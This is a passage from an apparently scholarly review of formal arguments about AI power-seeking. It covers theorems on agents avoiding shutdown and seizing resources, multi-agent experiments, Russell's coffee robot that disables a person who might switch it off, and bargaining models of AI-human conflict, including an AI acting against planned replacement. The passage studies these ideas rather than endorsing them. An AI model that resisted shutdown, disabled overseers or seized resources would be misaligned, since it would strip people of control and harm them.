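Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good goal. But they argued that designers may still find it hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes training into account by considering only the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In one example, the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

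Training of this kind does not constrain rewards in states that the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards produces another compatible goal. Suppose that a trained agent enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to n states that it can revisit indefinitely. If a compatible goal makes shutting down best, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the n states. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to the other state repeatedly, so the swapped goal makes it better to keep running if the agent is patient enough. Each goal that favours shutdown yields n goals that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is again three in four.

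Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training, each equally likely. They also assume that the model has finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the discount factor γ is high. They further assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new situation.

The random choice from the set is the hardest assumption to accept, and Thorstad's objection applies to it again. The CoinRun agent carried a simple goal that had worked before into the new levels, not an arbitrary list of rewards. If training tends to produce such goals, an agent's values in new situations will depend heavily on its values in old ones. The assumption about unreachable states also becomes less realistic as developers train systems on a wider range of situations. The theorem establishes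 that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but not how often training produces such goals.

### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney wanted a result that relies less on the details of reinforcement learning, such as rewards that arrive at every step. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many outcomes, and it maximises expected utility over those outcomes. He represents our ignorance of what the agent values by drawing its utilities at random under three conditions: every permutation of the utilities is equally likely, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers at least one outcome to another.

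Power, in this model, is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, one of which has more power. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is practically certain to. The grade depends on what "a wider range" means:

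| Definition of power | When one position has more power than another | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all of the other's lotteries and some more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own range, so it can improve on them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

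Survival roughly fits the definition by inclusion. A living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, and it also has other choices. Free information fits too, at least in the weaker sense that it never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore it.

Tarsney's Proposition 2 concerns interiority, which covers all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power. Suppose an agent can aim at any of three outcomes. Without a grant of money, it gets the outcome it aims at with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.25. With the grant, these figures become 0.6 and 0.2. The agent does better with the grant unless it values all three outcomes equally. An agent that cares about only one outcome would accept nearly a one in six risk of losing all chance of that outcome to get the grant, since five sixths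 of 0.6 is 0.5.

Tarsney uses this willingness to run risks to answer Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. The mathematics may be simple, but it has consequences for what agents would give up. He admits that treating money as helpful for every possible end involves "quite a bit of idealization". The result would fail if the grant made even one outcome, such as staying poor, harder to reach.

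Most real choices do not fit any of the four definitions, because each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and let us predict, without knowing more about an agent's goals, which position it will probably choose.

His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out instead of facing a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. An AI choosing between stronger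 defences and a more ambitious project might face this kind of choice, and it could not decide between them just from the fact that power is useful.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better, whatever it wants, so there is no need to compare different kinds of influence. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline to seek it if its prospects were already very good or if trying would badly set back its goals. If AI agents have many powerful rivals, and nobody can hope for anything close to full control, Tarsney thinks we may learn "relatively little" about what they will do from the convergence of power.

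### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he finds much less convergence. He assigns a value to every world, meaning a complete way things might go. He assumes that all worlds have the same expected value, that each world's value is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and that the values are independent of one another. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one action is to acquire a fortune and the other is to go without it.

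Biases appear when there are more than two actions, or when further choices follow. The agent is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action that will certainly bring about one particular world can have an extremely high or low expected utility, while one that could lead to any of a thousand worlds has an expected utility close to average, because the good and bad worlds mostly cancel out. The predictable action is therefore more often either the best or the worst of three or more.

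Gallow proves this for values that follow a normal distribution. He measures an action's predictability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results, which is 1 for a certain result and 1/2 for an even spread over four worlds. If one action has a certain result and the results of two others are spread over a vast number of worlds, the certain one is best about half the time and the others about a quarter of the time each. With n actions, the agent chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so a quarter is the minimum for three actions.

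In many cases, the agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose new desires would certainly lead it to choose prize a, while its present desires would leave it free to choose a or b. Before changing, the agent compares the one world where its desires change with the better of the two where they don't. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

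The same reasoning produces a bias towards having more choices later. If an agent can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for ten days, it will take the first prize only if that is the best of the ten, so it waits nine times in ten. This resembles what Turner and colleagues found about keeping options open, but Gallow warns against reading it as a bias towards survival. In another of his examples, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it lives. Other things being equal, a random agent that plans ahead and sticks to its plan is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing.

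Gallow finds no comparable bias towards resources, technology or greater intelligence. Acquiring these doesn't generally leave less to chance, and an agent that makes itself more intelligent may find its later choices harder to predict. An agent can also be more likely to choose one option than another without being likely to choose either. If someone asks Gallow for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either.

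### Whether the route matters

Tarsney and Gallow disagree mainly about what an agent's goals can concern. Tarsney assigns random utilities to final outcomes, and an agent can often reach the same outcome by several routes. Gallow assigns them to entire worlds, including the choices the agent makes along the way, so an agent can prefer not to interrupt its calculation of pi. He calls decisions of this kind "grand world" decisions and argues that they are the right ones to study because real agents face the real world.

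This makes a large difference in the grant example. In Tarsney's model, practically every random agent takes the money. In Gallow's, reaching an outcome with the grant and reaching it without are different worlds, so there are six values to draw instead of three. If all six are independent draws from the same normal distribution, about 56 per cent of agents take the money. The figure is slightly above half because the grant makes the result of the agent's later choice less chancy, and the bias against leaving things to chance favours that. So even on Gallow's assumptions, a resource that reliably improves the odds has a small advantage.

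Gallow's assumption seems too strong for many goals. It implies that an agent's valuing a chess win on a fast computer is no evidence that it values a win on a slow one. The chess robot cares about winning and hardly at all about how it wins, and Tarsney's model suits goals like that better. But Tarsney's model leaves out agents that object to the means themselves, as Thorstad objects to robbing a bank.

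Tarsney grants that such objections would rule out absolute convergence, since an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power. He suspects that the weaker grades would still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it. That argument applies only to someone who lacks such knowledge. Developers who train systems to avoid taking things from people are trying to make systems much more likely to dislike power than to like it. If they succeed, a theorem about randomly drawn goals will be a poor guide to the systems they build.

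## When one agent's gain is another's loss

Two agents can both want a lot of resources without competing for them. They compete over a resource only if it is rival (one agent's use of it leaves less for the other), there is less of it than they could use together, and both need it. Two chess robots sharing a building full of computers can show how each condition might fail.

Suppose both robots want a table of solved endgames. This resource is not rival, because the table is a file and each robot can have a copy without the other losing anything.

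Processors are rival, meaning two programs can't use the same one at once, but they aren't always scarce. If the building had 100 processors and neither program could use more than 30, at least 40 would always be idle, and neither program would play better if the other had fewer.

Suppose one agent runs only on graphics chips and another only on ordinary processors. Both kinds of chip could run short without the agents competing for them, because each agent needs a different kind. But both kinds need electricity and cost money, so the agents may still compete for the power supply or the budget.

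### Abundance and separate niches

Scarcity depends on demand as well as supply. If every extra processor made the robots play slightly better, neither 100 nor a million would be enough. Yudkowsky uses this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to argue against the idea that the solar system is too large for a superintelligence to bother with Earth. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, since being able to afford it easily gives the man no reason to pay.

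The argument assumes an agent with an open-ended use for energy. If the agent also values every joule equally, Earth's sunlight is worth as much to it when it has the rest of the Sun's output as when it has nothing else. Abundance helps protect people only if extra energy becomes less valuable to the agent as it acquires more. In that case, even a weak concern for people could outweigh what the agent would gain by taking Earth's sunlight.

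Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, questions how much human and machine needs would overlap. People need a habitable planet, while machine industry needs energy, raw materials and a way to get rid of heat, so the best places for each may differ. Potapov suggests Mars as a possible site because it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many metals. During a long construction period, the machines would still depend on Earth for precision parts and specialised tools. Their needs would therefore overlap most with ours at the start, before the machines could sustain themselves elsewhere. An agent that prefers Mars may also still have some use for Earth.

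### An agent indifferent to an inhabited region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to examine whether a powerful agent would leave people alone. The model's universe has separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows a plan with the highest possible total.

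Suppose people live in one region and the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. The region can still be a source of supplies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that gives back whatever the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which costs energy at first and repays it later. (Their formal definition is stricter, since every single step must return what it used.)

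They prove three theorems:

1. If the agent can fit a cheap lunch in the inhabited region into one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region. This may be only a tie, because a plan that leaves the region alone could be equally good.
2. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, every best plan takes something from the region.
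3. If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still takes something from it, provided that the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's total.

For example, suppose an agent makes paperclips in one region and has enough energy for 100. Fuel from the inhabited region would provide enough for ten more, after subtracting the energy used to extract it. The indifferent agent takes the fuel. It would also take it if it already had energy for a million paperclips, because it could still make ten more. But if it had only enough wire for 100, the fuel wouldn't let it make any more, so it would have no reason to take it.

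If the agent counts the ruin of the inhabited region as a loss of six paperclips, it still takes the fuel, because it gains ten. If it counts the ruin as a loss of 15, it leaves the fuel when taking it would ruin the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's three theorems establish that the agent takes something from the region, which might be a little sunlight whose loss harms no one. This result is weaker than their conclusion that intelligent agents will "tend to seize all available resources".

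### What changes when the agent cares

A toy example in the same paper, the Bit Universe, gives a stronger result. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which produces one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others.

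Suppose the inhabited region starts as 1010, and its residents like it that way. The table shows what the agent does to it.

| The agent's attitude to the region | What the agent does | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, with plenty of 0s to improve elsewhere | Burns every cell for energy | XXXX |
| Wants 1s there, with no energy from elsewhere | Burns one 0 to pay for changing the other | 1X11 |
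| Wants 1s there, with plenty of energy from elsewhere | Changes both 0s | 1111 |

An agent that is indifferent to a region uses it for resources. An agent whose utility function depends on the region's state has a reason to improve the region, but by its own standard. The residents lose their pattern in all three cases.

Thorstad objects that the importance of the inhabited region is a number set from outside the model, presumably by the designers, who could make it large. The agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it. This is a good reply to the first row of the table but not to the last, where the region receives all the energy it can use and the residents still do not get what they want. They are safe only if the agent values roughly what they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think such agreement is unlikely because human preferences are complicated and independent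 of the agent's, but Thorstad is right that their theorems do not support that claim.

The model is more useful against the argument from abundance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that most energy may lie beyond Earth, and that computers may be easier to cool in space. They answer that an agent can take resources from both places, so what matters is whether stripping Earth would use more resources than it yielded. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Given how much people already extract, they find it hard to believe that this energy would not be worth collecting.

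That judgement leaves out most of the ways people might respond. The model includes residents only as part of how a region responds to the agent's actions, and the agent can predict that response perfectly. The model allows for trade when trade yields more than taking, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that it handles other powerful agents only crudely. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an informal summary of the paper, also objected to calling the result a proof of instrumental convergence. The commenter expected the convergence found in the toy model to survive changes to the model and apply to the real world, but argued that someone still has to show this.

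### A conjecture about other agents

The theorems on POWER leave a similar gap. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results on shutdown to conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In the same discussion, they write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

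Turner's dissertation adds the premises that resources are finite and that people want them for purposes that most possible AI goals do not share. Turner speculates from these that optimal agents would seek nearly all available resources and so tend to come into conflict with people. But a finite supply can still be ample, as the idle processors show, so the conclusion also requires agents that want more than there is.

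One could try to derive the conjecture from an agent's tendency to keep its options open, since resources create options and people might use resources to close off some of the agent's. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad replies that disempowering people may also close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also want to keep its options open without wanting to make them as secure as possible.

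Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, proved a result about the power of several agents at once. He defined a player's power as the best average reward it could get across its possible goals if the other players kept their current strategies. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match, while the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every round, but the second could win every round by switching to tails. Each therefore has a power of 1, although only one point can be won. If both choose at random, neither can average more than half a point, so their powers add up to 1.

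Stavrianos showed that this holds for every constant-sum game, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player is responding as well as possible to the others. Power therefore becomes scarcer as play improves, because players lose the chance to exploit one another's mistakes. But in a two-player constant-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss by definition, so the theorem cannot show that agents with unrelated goals will be opponents.

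### POWER for two agents

To find out, Harris and Suo (2022), in *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, needed a measure of POWER that allowed any relationship between two agents' goals. They could not simply assume that both agents play at equilibrium, because a game can have several equilibria with different rewards. They had the agents learn one after the other instead:

1. Draw a goal for a "human" and a goal for an "AI". Each goal is a list of rewards, one for every possible state of the world.
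2. Let the human learn the best policy for its goal while the AI moves at random.
3. Hold the human's policy fixed, and let the AI learn the best policy for its own goal against it.
4. Calculate how much reward each agent collects from every starting state, and average the results over many pairs of goals.

The fixed policy represents an AI that learns so much faster than people do that they seem to stand still. The human's POWER in state s is then:

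POWER<sub>H</sub>(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V<sub>H</sub>(s) − R<sub>H</sub>(s)]

This is the single-agent formula applied to the human's rewards, except that V<sub>H</sub>(s) is what the human collects from s onwards when both agents follow their learned policies, and E averages over pairs of goals. The AI's POWER has the same form but uses the AI's rewards.

The human's score therefore measures how well the human does with a policy learned before the AI became capable, rather than with an optimal policy.

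### The experiment on nine squares

The first experiment used a three-by-three grid. Each of the two agents could stand on any square, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. At each step, each agent could stay still or move to a neighbouring square. They could share a square, and neither could block the other. The centre offers the most moves and the corners the fewest.

When the two agents always had identical goals, they also had identical POWER in every state. The human did slightly better when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). It gained more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own because the AI pursued the same goal with a better policy.

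Harris and Suo then drew the two goals independently, so that knowing one revealed nothing about the other. The human now had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and the AI stood in a corner, and it had less POWER when the AI had more moves available. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that one agent's POWER tended to be low where the other's was high. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because the agents valued different states but did not have opposed goals.

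Harris and Suo also measured how similar the goals had to be to remove the effect. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2. They produced that reward correlation by giving the agents identical goals in a fifth of the draws and unrelated goals in the rest, rather than by making every pair of goals slightly alike. They note that another way of mixing goals could give a different threshold.

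### How much the design decides

The agents' interests clash even though the grid contains no food, energy or money, because each goal assigns a random reward to every joint state. The human might get a high reward for standing in a corner while the AI is in the centre, and a low one for standing in the same corner after the AI has moved. Only one joint state can exist at a time, and each agent controls half of it, so the state is in effect a rival resource.

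The conflict would disappear if each agent's reward depended only on its own square. Neither agent's position would then affect the other's POWER, and the correlation across the 81 states would be zero. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when unrelated goals concern the same things, but not how often goals will overlap in this way.

The conflict on the grid is also mostly one-sided. The human has less POWER when the AI has more moves, but the human's position makes almost no difference to the AI's POWER. The human would therefore gain more by limiting the AI's options than the AI would by limiting the human's, which is the opposite of what someone worried about AIs taking things from people would expect.

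This is probably in large part because the human's policy is frozen. The human learned it beside an AI that moved at random, and keeps following it when the AI starts to pursue a goal. A real person whose plans kept failing would change them. The AI can exploit a policy that never changes, so it does well wherever the human stands. Harris and Suo regard the setup as a model of the limiting case in which AI learns vastly faster than people, not of the period before it.

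The AI also knows exactly how the human will behave, so it never has to guess what the human wants. The human cannot make threats or offers. The random rewards raise the same difficulty as in the single-agent theorems.

Correlation is also a crude measure of whether two agents want the same things, as Harris and Suo acknowledge. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and a human and an AI give 99 of them the same scores, from 1 to 99. The human gives the last outcome 0 and the AI gives it 100. The correlation between their scores is about 0.94, yet an AI that can choose freely will pick the outcome the human likes least.

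The correlation between the agents' POWER has limits too. It does not measure how much is at stake, because it would be the same if the best and worst states differed by a thousandth as much. It can also be positive when the agents conflict over particular things. Harris and Suo imagine two friends playing the building game Minecraft who generally benefit from each other's work. Their POWER might be positively correlated overall, but if one of them mines a block of gold, the other cannot mine that block.

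Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They found negative correlations again in a larger maze, where they also varied how far ahead the agents planned. These results count against the idea that agents' interests can conflict only if their goals are opposed, but they are weak evidence about how much conflict to expect between real AI systems and people.

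### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment with a less arbitrary goal and a resource that is easier to recognise. The researchers placed three agents on grids with walls and boxes: a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move the boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square, and a new target appeared whenever they succeeded. Boxes could block their way, so clear paths could be scarce.

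Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's actions influence the state of the world a few steps later. The assistant's objective did not include the bystander. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander was worse off in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids.

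These percentages count any loss, however small, and the user and bystander again followed fixed policies. A shortage of space made the harm possible, but its rate changed greatly when Yang and colleagues gave the assistant a different objective in the same layouts. A more capable assistant did not always do more harm.

### Shared goals and poor knowledge

Agents with unrelated goals can have conflicting interests, and agents with identical goals might too if they can't predict each other. Identical goals prevented conflict on the nine squares, where the AI knew exactly what the human would do. A reader of the post by Harris and Suo asked what would happen without that knowledge. Suppose two agents want to build exactly the same house, but neither can tell what is going on inside the other. Each might conclude that it has to survive to supervise the work, or the house will turn out wrong.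 Both might then protect themselves, gather resources, and end up fighting over them.

The model can't be used to answer this question, because it assumes that the AI has all the relevant information about the human's policy and that the human learns its policy without considering a capable AI. But a simple case suggests that the worry is sound. Suppose there is one spare battery, and whichever robot gets it will finish the house. Each robot knows its own abilities well and gives itself a 95 per cent chance of building the house correctly, but it knows little about the other robot and gives it only 70 per cent. Each therefore expects their shared goal to go better if the other goes without the battery, so they compete for it even though they want the same thing.

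If both robots are 95 per cent reliable, it makes no difference which one gets the battery, and any effort spent securing it is wasted. If they could check each other's abilities and goals, the dispute would end, because both want the battery to go to the better builder. But two robots that wanted to build different houses could know everything about each other and still both want the battery.

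## Whether competition leads to hostility

Two robots that both want the last battery could toss a coin for it, bid for it, or try to disable each other. Whether they fight depends on what each would lose by each option and how much each cares about harm to the other.

An agent can harm others as a side effect. If it covers farmland with factories, the farmers starve, but it would have built the same factories on empty land. It can also use harm as a means. If the farmers keep cutting its power lines, it has a reason to disable them, though it would leave them alone if they couldn't interfere. Lastly, an agent may want to harm the farmers, and would then do so even if it gained nothing else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI that is told to cure cancer. Without wanting to harm anyone, it might spread robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere as a side effect, or kidnap people as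 a means of getting test subjects.

The convergence argument does not depend on agents wanting to harm people. Side effects of acquiring resources are enough to show that people could be in danger. To show that agents will be hostile, the argument must show that they would harm people as a means to their goals. Side effects can lead to this kind of harm, because people who are losing their farmland to an agent will probably resist, which gives even an indifferent agent a reason to disable them.

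Zador and LeCun argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not create an urge to dominate. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that machines will wish to harm people, but it does not apply to the other two kinds of harm.

### Russell's coffee robot

The simplest case of harm as a means is Russell's coffee robot, which is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables a person who might switch it off. If delivery is worth 1 and the person has a chance p of switching the robot off, the robot expects a reward of 1 − p if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses the button first, so it presses whenever p is above zero. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell stressed how little this result required: "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

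Zador objects that people would retaliate, perhaps with "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robot. To include this, suppose that pressing the button leads others to stop the robot with probability q. The robot's chance of success is then 1 − q if it presses and 1 − p if it doesn't, where p is the chance of being switched off, so it presses only if q is smaller than p. If the chance of a switch-off is 1 per cent and the chance of retaliation is 5 per cent, it leaves the person alone.

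An omnipotent robot would not fear retaliation for killing people, but Zador thought it would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared killing to choosing 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is a correct answer but not a natural one. He thought people imagine the robot killing because humans tend to default to killing as a solution.

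Russell replied that he had only claimed that pressing the button was optimal in the problem as he defined it, and changing the problem does not refute that. He also said that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes safety researchers are trying to avoid. The force field hurts no one, but it keeps people from the switch, so it is still a mild form of hostility.

Zador's point about retaliation seems stronger to me than his point about alternatives, because it gives the robot a reason to prefer peace.

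Zador's argument relies on counting plans, much as the theorems in an earlier section rely on counting goals. But a robot does not pick its plan at random, so having many harmless plans available does not make it likely to choose one. If its objective gives no weight to the person, it will choose the harmful plan whenever that plan is even slightly faster or more reliable than the rest.

LeCun compared the safeguards he expected in a machine's objective to the brakes in a car, which no designer would leave out. If those safeguards failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically, since even a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself. They could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. LeCun expected the second machine to always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared such machines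 to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Bengio thought Russell was worried that the defensive machines might also have the wrong values, and would be armed. Russell pointed to fossil-fuel companies. Nobody designed them to threaten humanity, but they pursued a fixed objective, profit, and in his view outmanoeuvred the rest of humanity for decades.

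### What the coffee problem assumes

The coffee problem proves that an agent can have a reason to disable someone without wishing them harm, but it doesn't show how often real agents will be in that position. In the problem, the robot perfectly pursues a fixed objective that gives no value to the person. Its button for disabling the person always works and has no downside, and nobody else responds. LeCun questions the assumption about the objective, and Zador questions the assumption that nobody responds.

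*Fetch The Coffee!* (2019), a post written the month after the debate, questions whether one machine could fit the whole story. It describes a "Javan Roomba", a simple appliance with a cup holder, whose programmers decided in advance what fetching coffee involves. This machine might scald someone's ankle, but it can't plan to kill anyone. The post also describes a "Promethean Servant", which can carry out requests that nobody trained it for. It has to work out for itself that the coffee should not arrive frozen, that a picture of coffee won't do, and that the route should not pass through Timbuktu. The post argues that it is odd to suppose such a machine would get all this right and still conclude that killing someone on the way is fine. General intelligence might therefore bring at least some safeguards with it.

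Commenters replied that the servant's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that fetching coffee properly is little evidence of how it would pursue that objective. One imagined it behaving perfectly upstairs while breeding creatures in the basement that constantly make easy requests. The example is far-fetched, but a machine can know what people would object to without giving their objections any weight. Still, the post weakens the idea that the toy problem makes the danger obvious. A machine that can plan around human resistance can also understand what people meant, so anyone arguing that it would be dangerous has to explain why it would not act on that understanding.

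### Why fighting is usually wasteful

Zador's retaliation is an example of a more general cost. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Whatever the outcome, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting. An explanation of war must therefore show what stops the two sides from finding a deal that both prefer, as well as showing that war has attractions for one side.

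Suppose two agents dispute 100 units of some resource. The stronger would win a fight with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and each loses 10 units by fighting. Fighting would leave the stronger agent with an average of 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units and the weaker with 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives the stronger agent between 60 and 80 units is better for both than fighting.

In general, if p is the stronger agent's chance of winning, as a share of the total, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the costs to the stronger and the weaker, both prefer peace whenever the stronger agent's share lies between

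p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as what they would together lose by fighting. Greater strength on one side shifts this range but does not eliminate it, so unequal strength alone does not cause war.

Inequality does determine the terms of peace. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and the stronger would win a war with probability 0.99 but lose 1 unit by fighting. It can expect 98 units from war, so it will accept peace only if the weaker agent gets at most 2. Fearon's result is therefore much more reassuring about violence than about how people would fare beside a vastly more powerful AI. An agent with nearly absolute power could take almost everything just by demanding it, because anyone who refused could expect to do worse.

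The result also assumes that neither side enjoys fighting. If the stronger agent in the first example wished to harm the weaker one, and valued the fight itself at 25 units more than it cost, it would accept no less than 95 units. The weaker agent would concede no more than 80, so they could not agree. The convergence argument does not require a wish to harm, but the absence of one still helps prevent fighting.

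Fearon also assumes that both sides are at least as happy with a sure share as with a gamble of the same average size. He thought this plausible for national leaders, who usually want to keep what they have, with Hitler as a possible exception. It may be less plausible for some artificial agents. Suppose the stronger agent needs 90 units for a project and has no use for less. War gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning 100 units and keeping 90 after costs. No fixed split works, because giving the stronger agent 90 would leave the weaker one with 10, which is less than the 20 it expects from war. Both would still do better than by fighting if they drew lots for the whole 100, with a 75 per cent chance for the stronger agent, provided the loser accepted the result.

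### How bargains fail

Agents may fail to find a deal because each knows things that the other does not. Suppose the stronger agent still puts its chance of winning at 0.7, but the weaker has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 0.6. The first demands at least 60 units and the second at least 50, but there are only 100 to share. Each side gains from exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other, even when the other is telling the truth. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan could not have convinced Russia just by announcing that its forces were better than Russia thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

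Artificial agents might do better if they could inspect one another's code and hardware, but they would have the same reason as Japan to hide any weakness or plan that an opponent could exploit.

Even agents that know everything about each other may be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace. Repeated interaction often supports cooperation, but it does not help here because the first betrayal kills the victim.

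A first-strike advantage can leave no bargain that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose the stronger agent wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if the weaker agent does. The stronger agent then needs at least 75 units to refrain from attacking. The weaker agent would win with probability 0.45 if it attacked first, which is worth 35 units after costs, so it will concede no more than 65. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been this large among states. He thought they more often narrowed the range of acceptable deals, which made war more likely.

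A shift in power causes a similar problem. Suppose people and an AI share 100 units a year, and each year counts for 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. People would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but from next year their chance falls permanently to 0.1. They lose 100 units by fighting, whether or not they win. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = 600 to them. Next year a war would be worth nothing to them, so the AI could demand everything and they could do no better than agree. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units this year, waiting would be worth only 100. The AI would promise better terms to avoid being attacked while it is weak, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise.

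People in this example attack to avoid the peace they would have to accept later, even if they don't expect the AI ever to attack them. The same reasoning applies to an AI that expects to become weaker because its maker plans to replace it. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of failed bargain to large, rapid shifts in power, which is worrying if AI capabilities grow quickly.

Some goods also seem impossible to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and only one party can have the final say over an off switch. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of the explanations, because the parties can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that a range of mutually preferable deals still exists when a good is indivisible, but that promises become more important.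 Whoever loses a lottery for the off switch has to hand it over, and may then have no way to enforce the rest of the deal.

### When a superintelligence might hold back

Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than force would. They accept that trading with people may be the easiest way for a machine to get what it needs, but only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

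*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026; first posted in November 2025) uses the same principle to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Thompson, an economist, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips from zinc that people own. He then removes people's protections one at a time and asks when the AI would still refrain from taking everything.

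| Situation | What the AI does instead of taking everything | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Trades | Punishing theft costs people less than putting up with it |
| The AI is immune to punishment, but people can move to a rival AI | Takes a limited share | The AI is patient enough |
| People cannot leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
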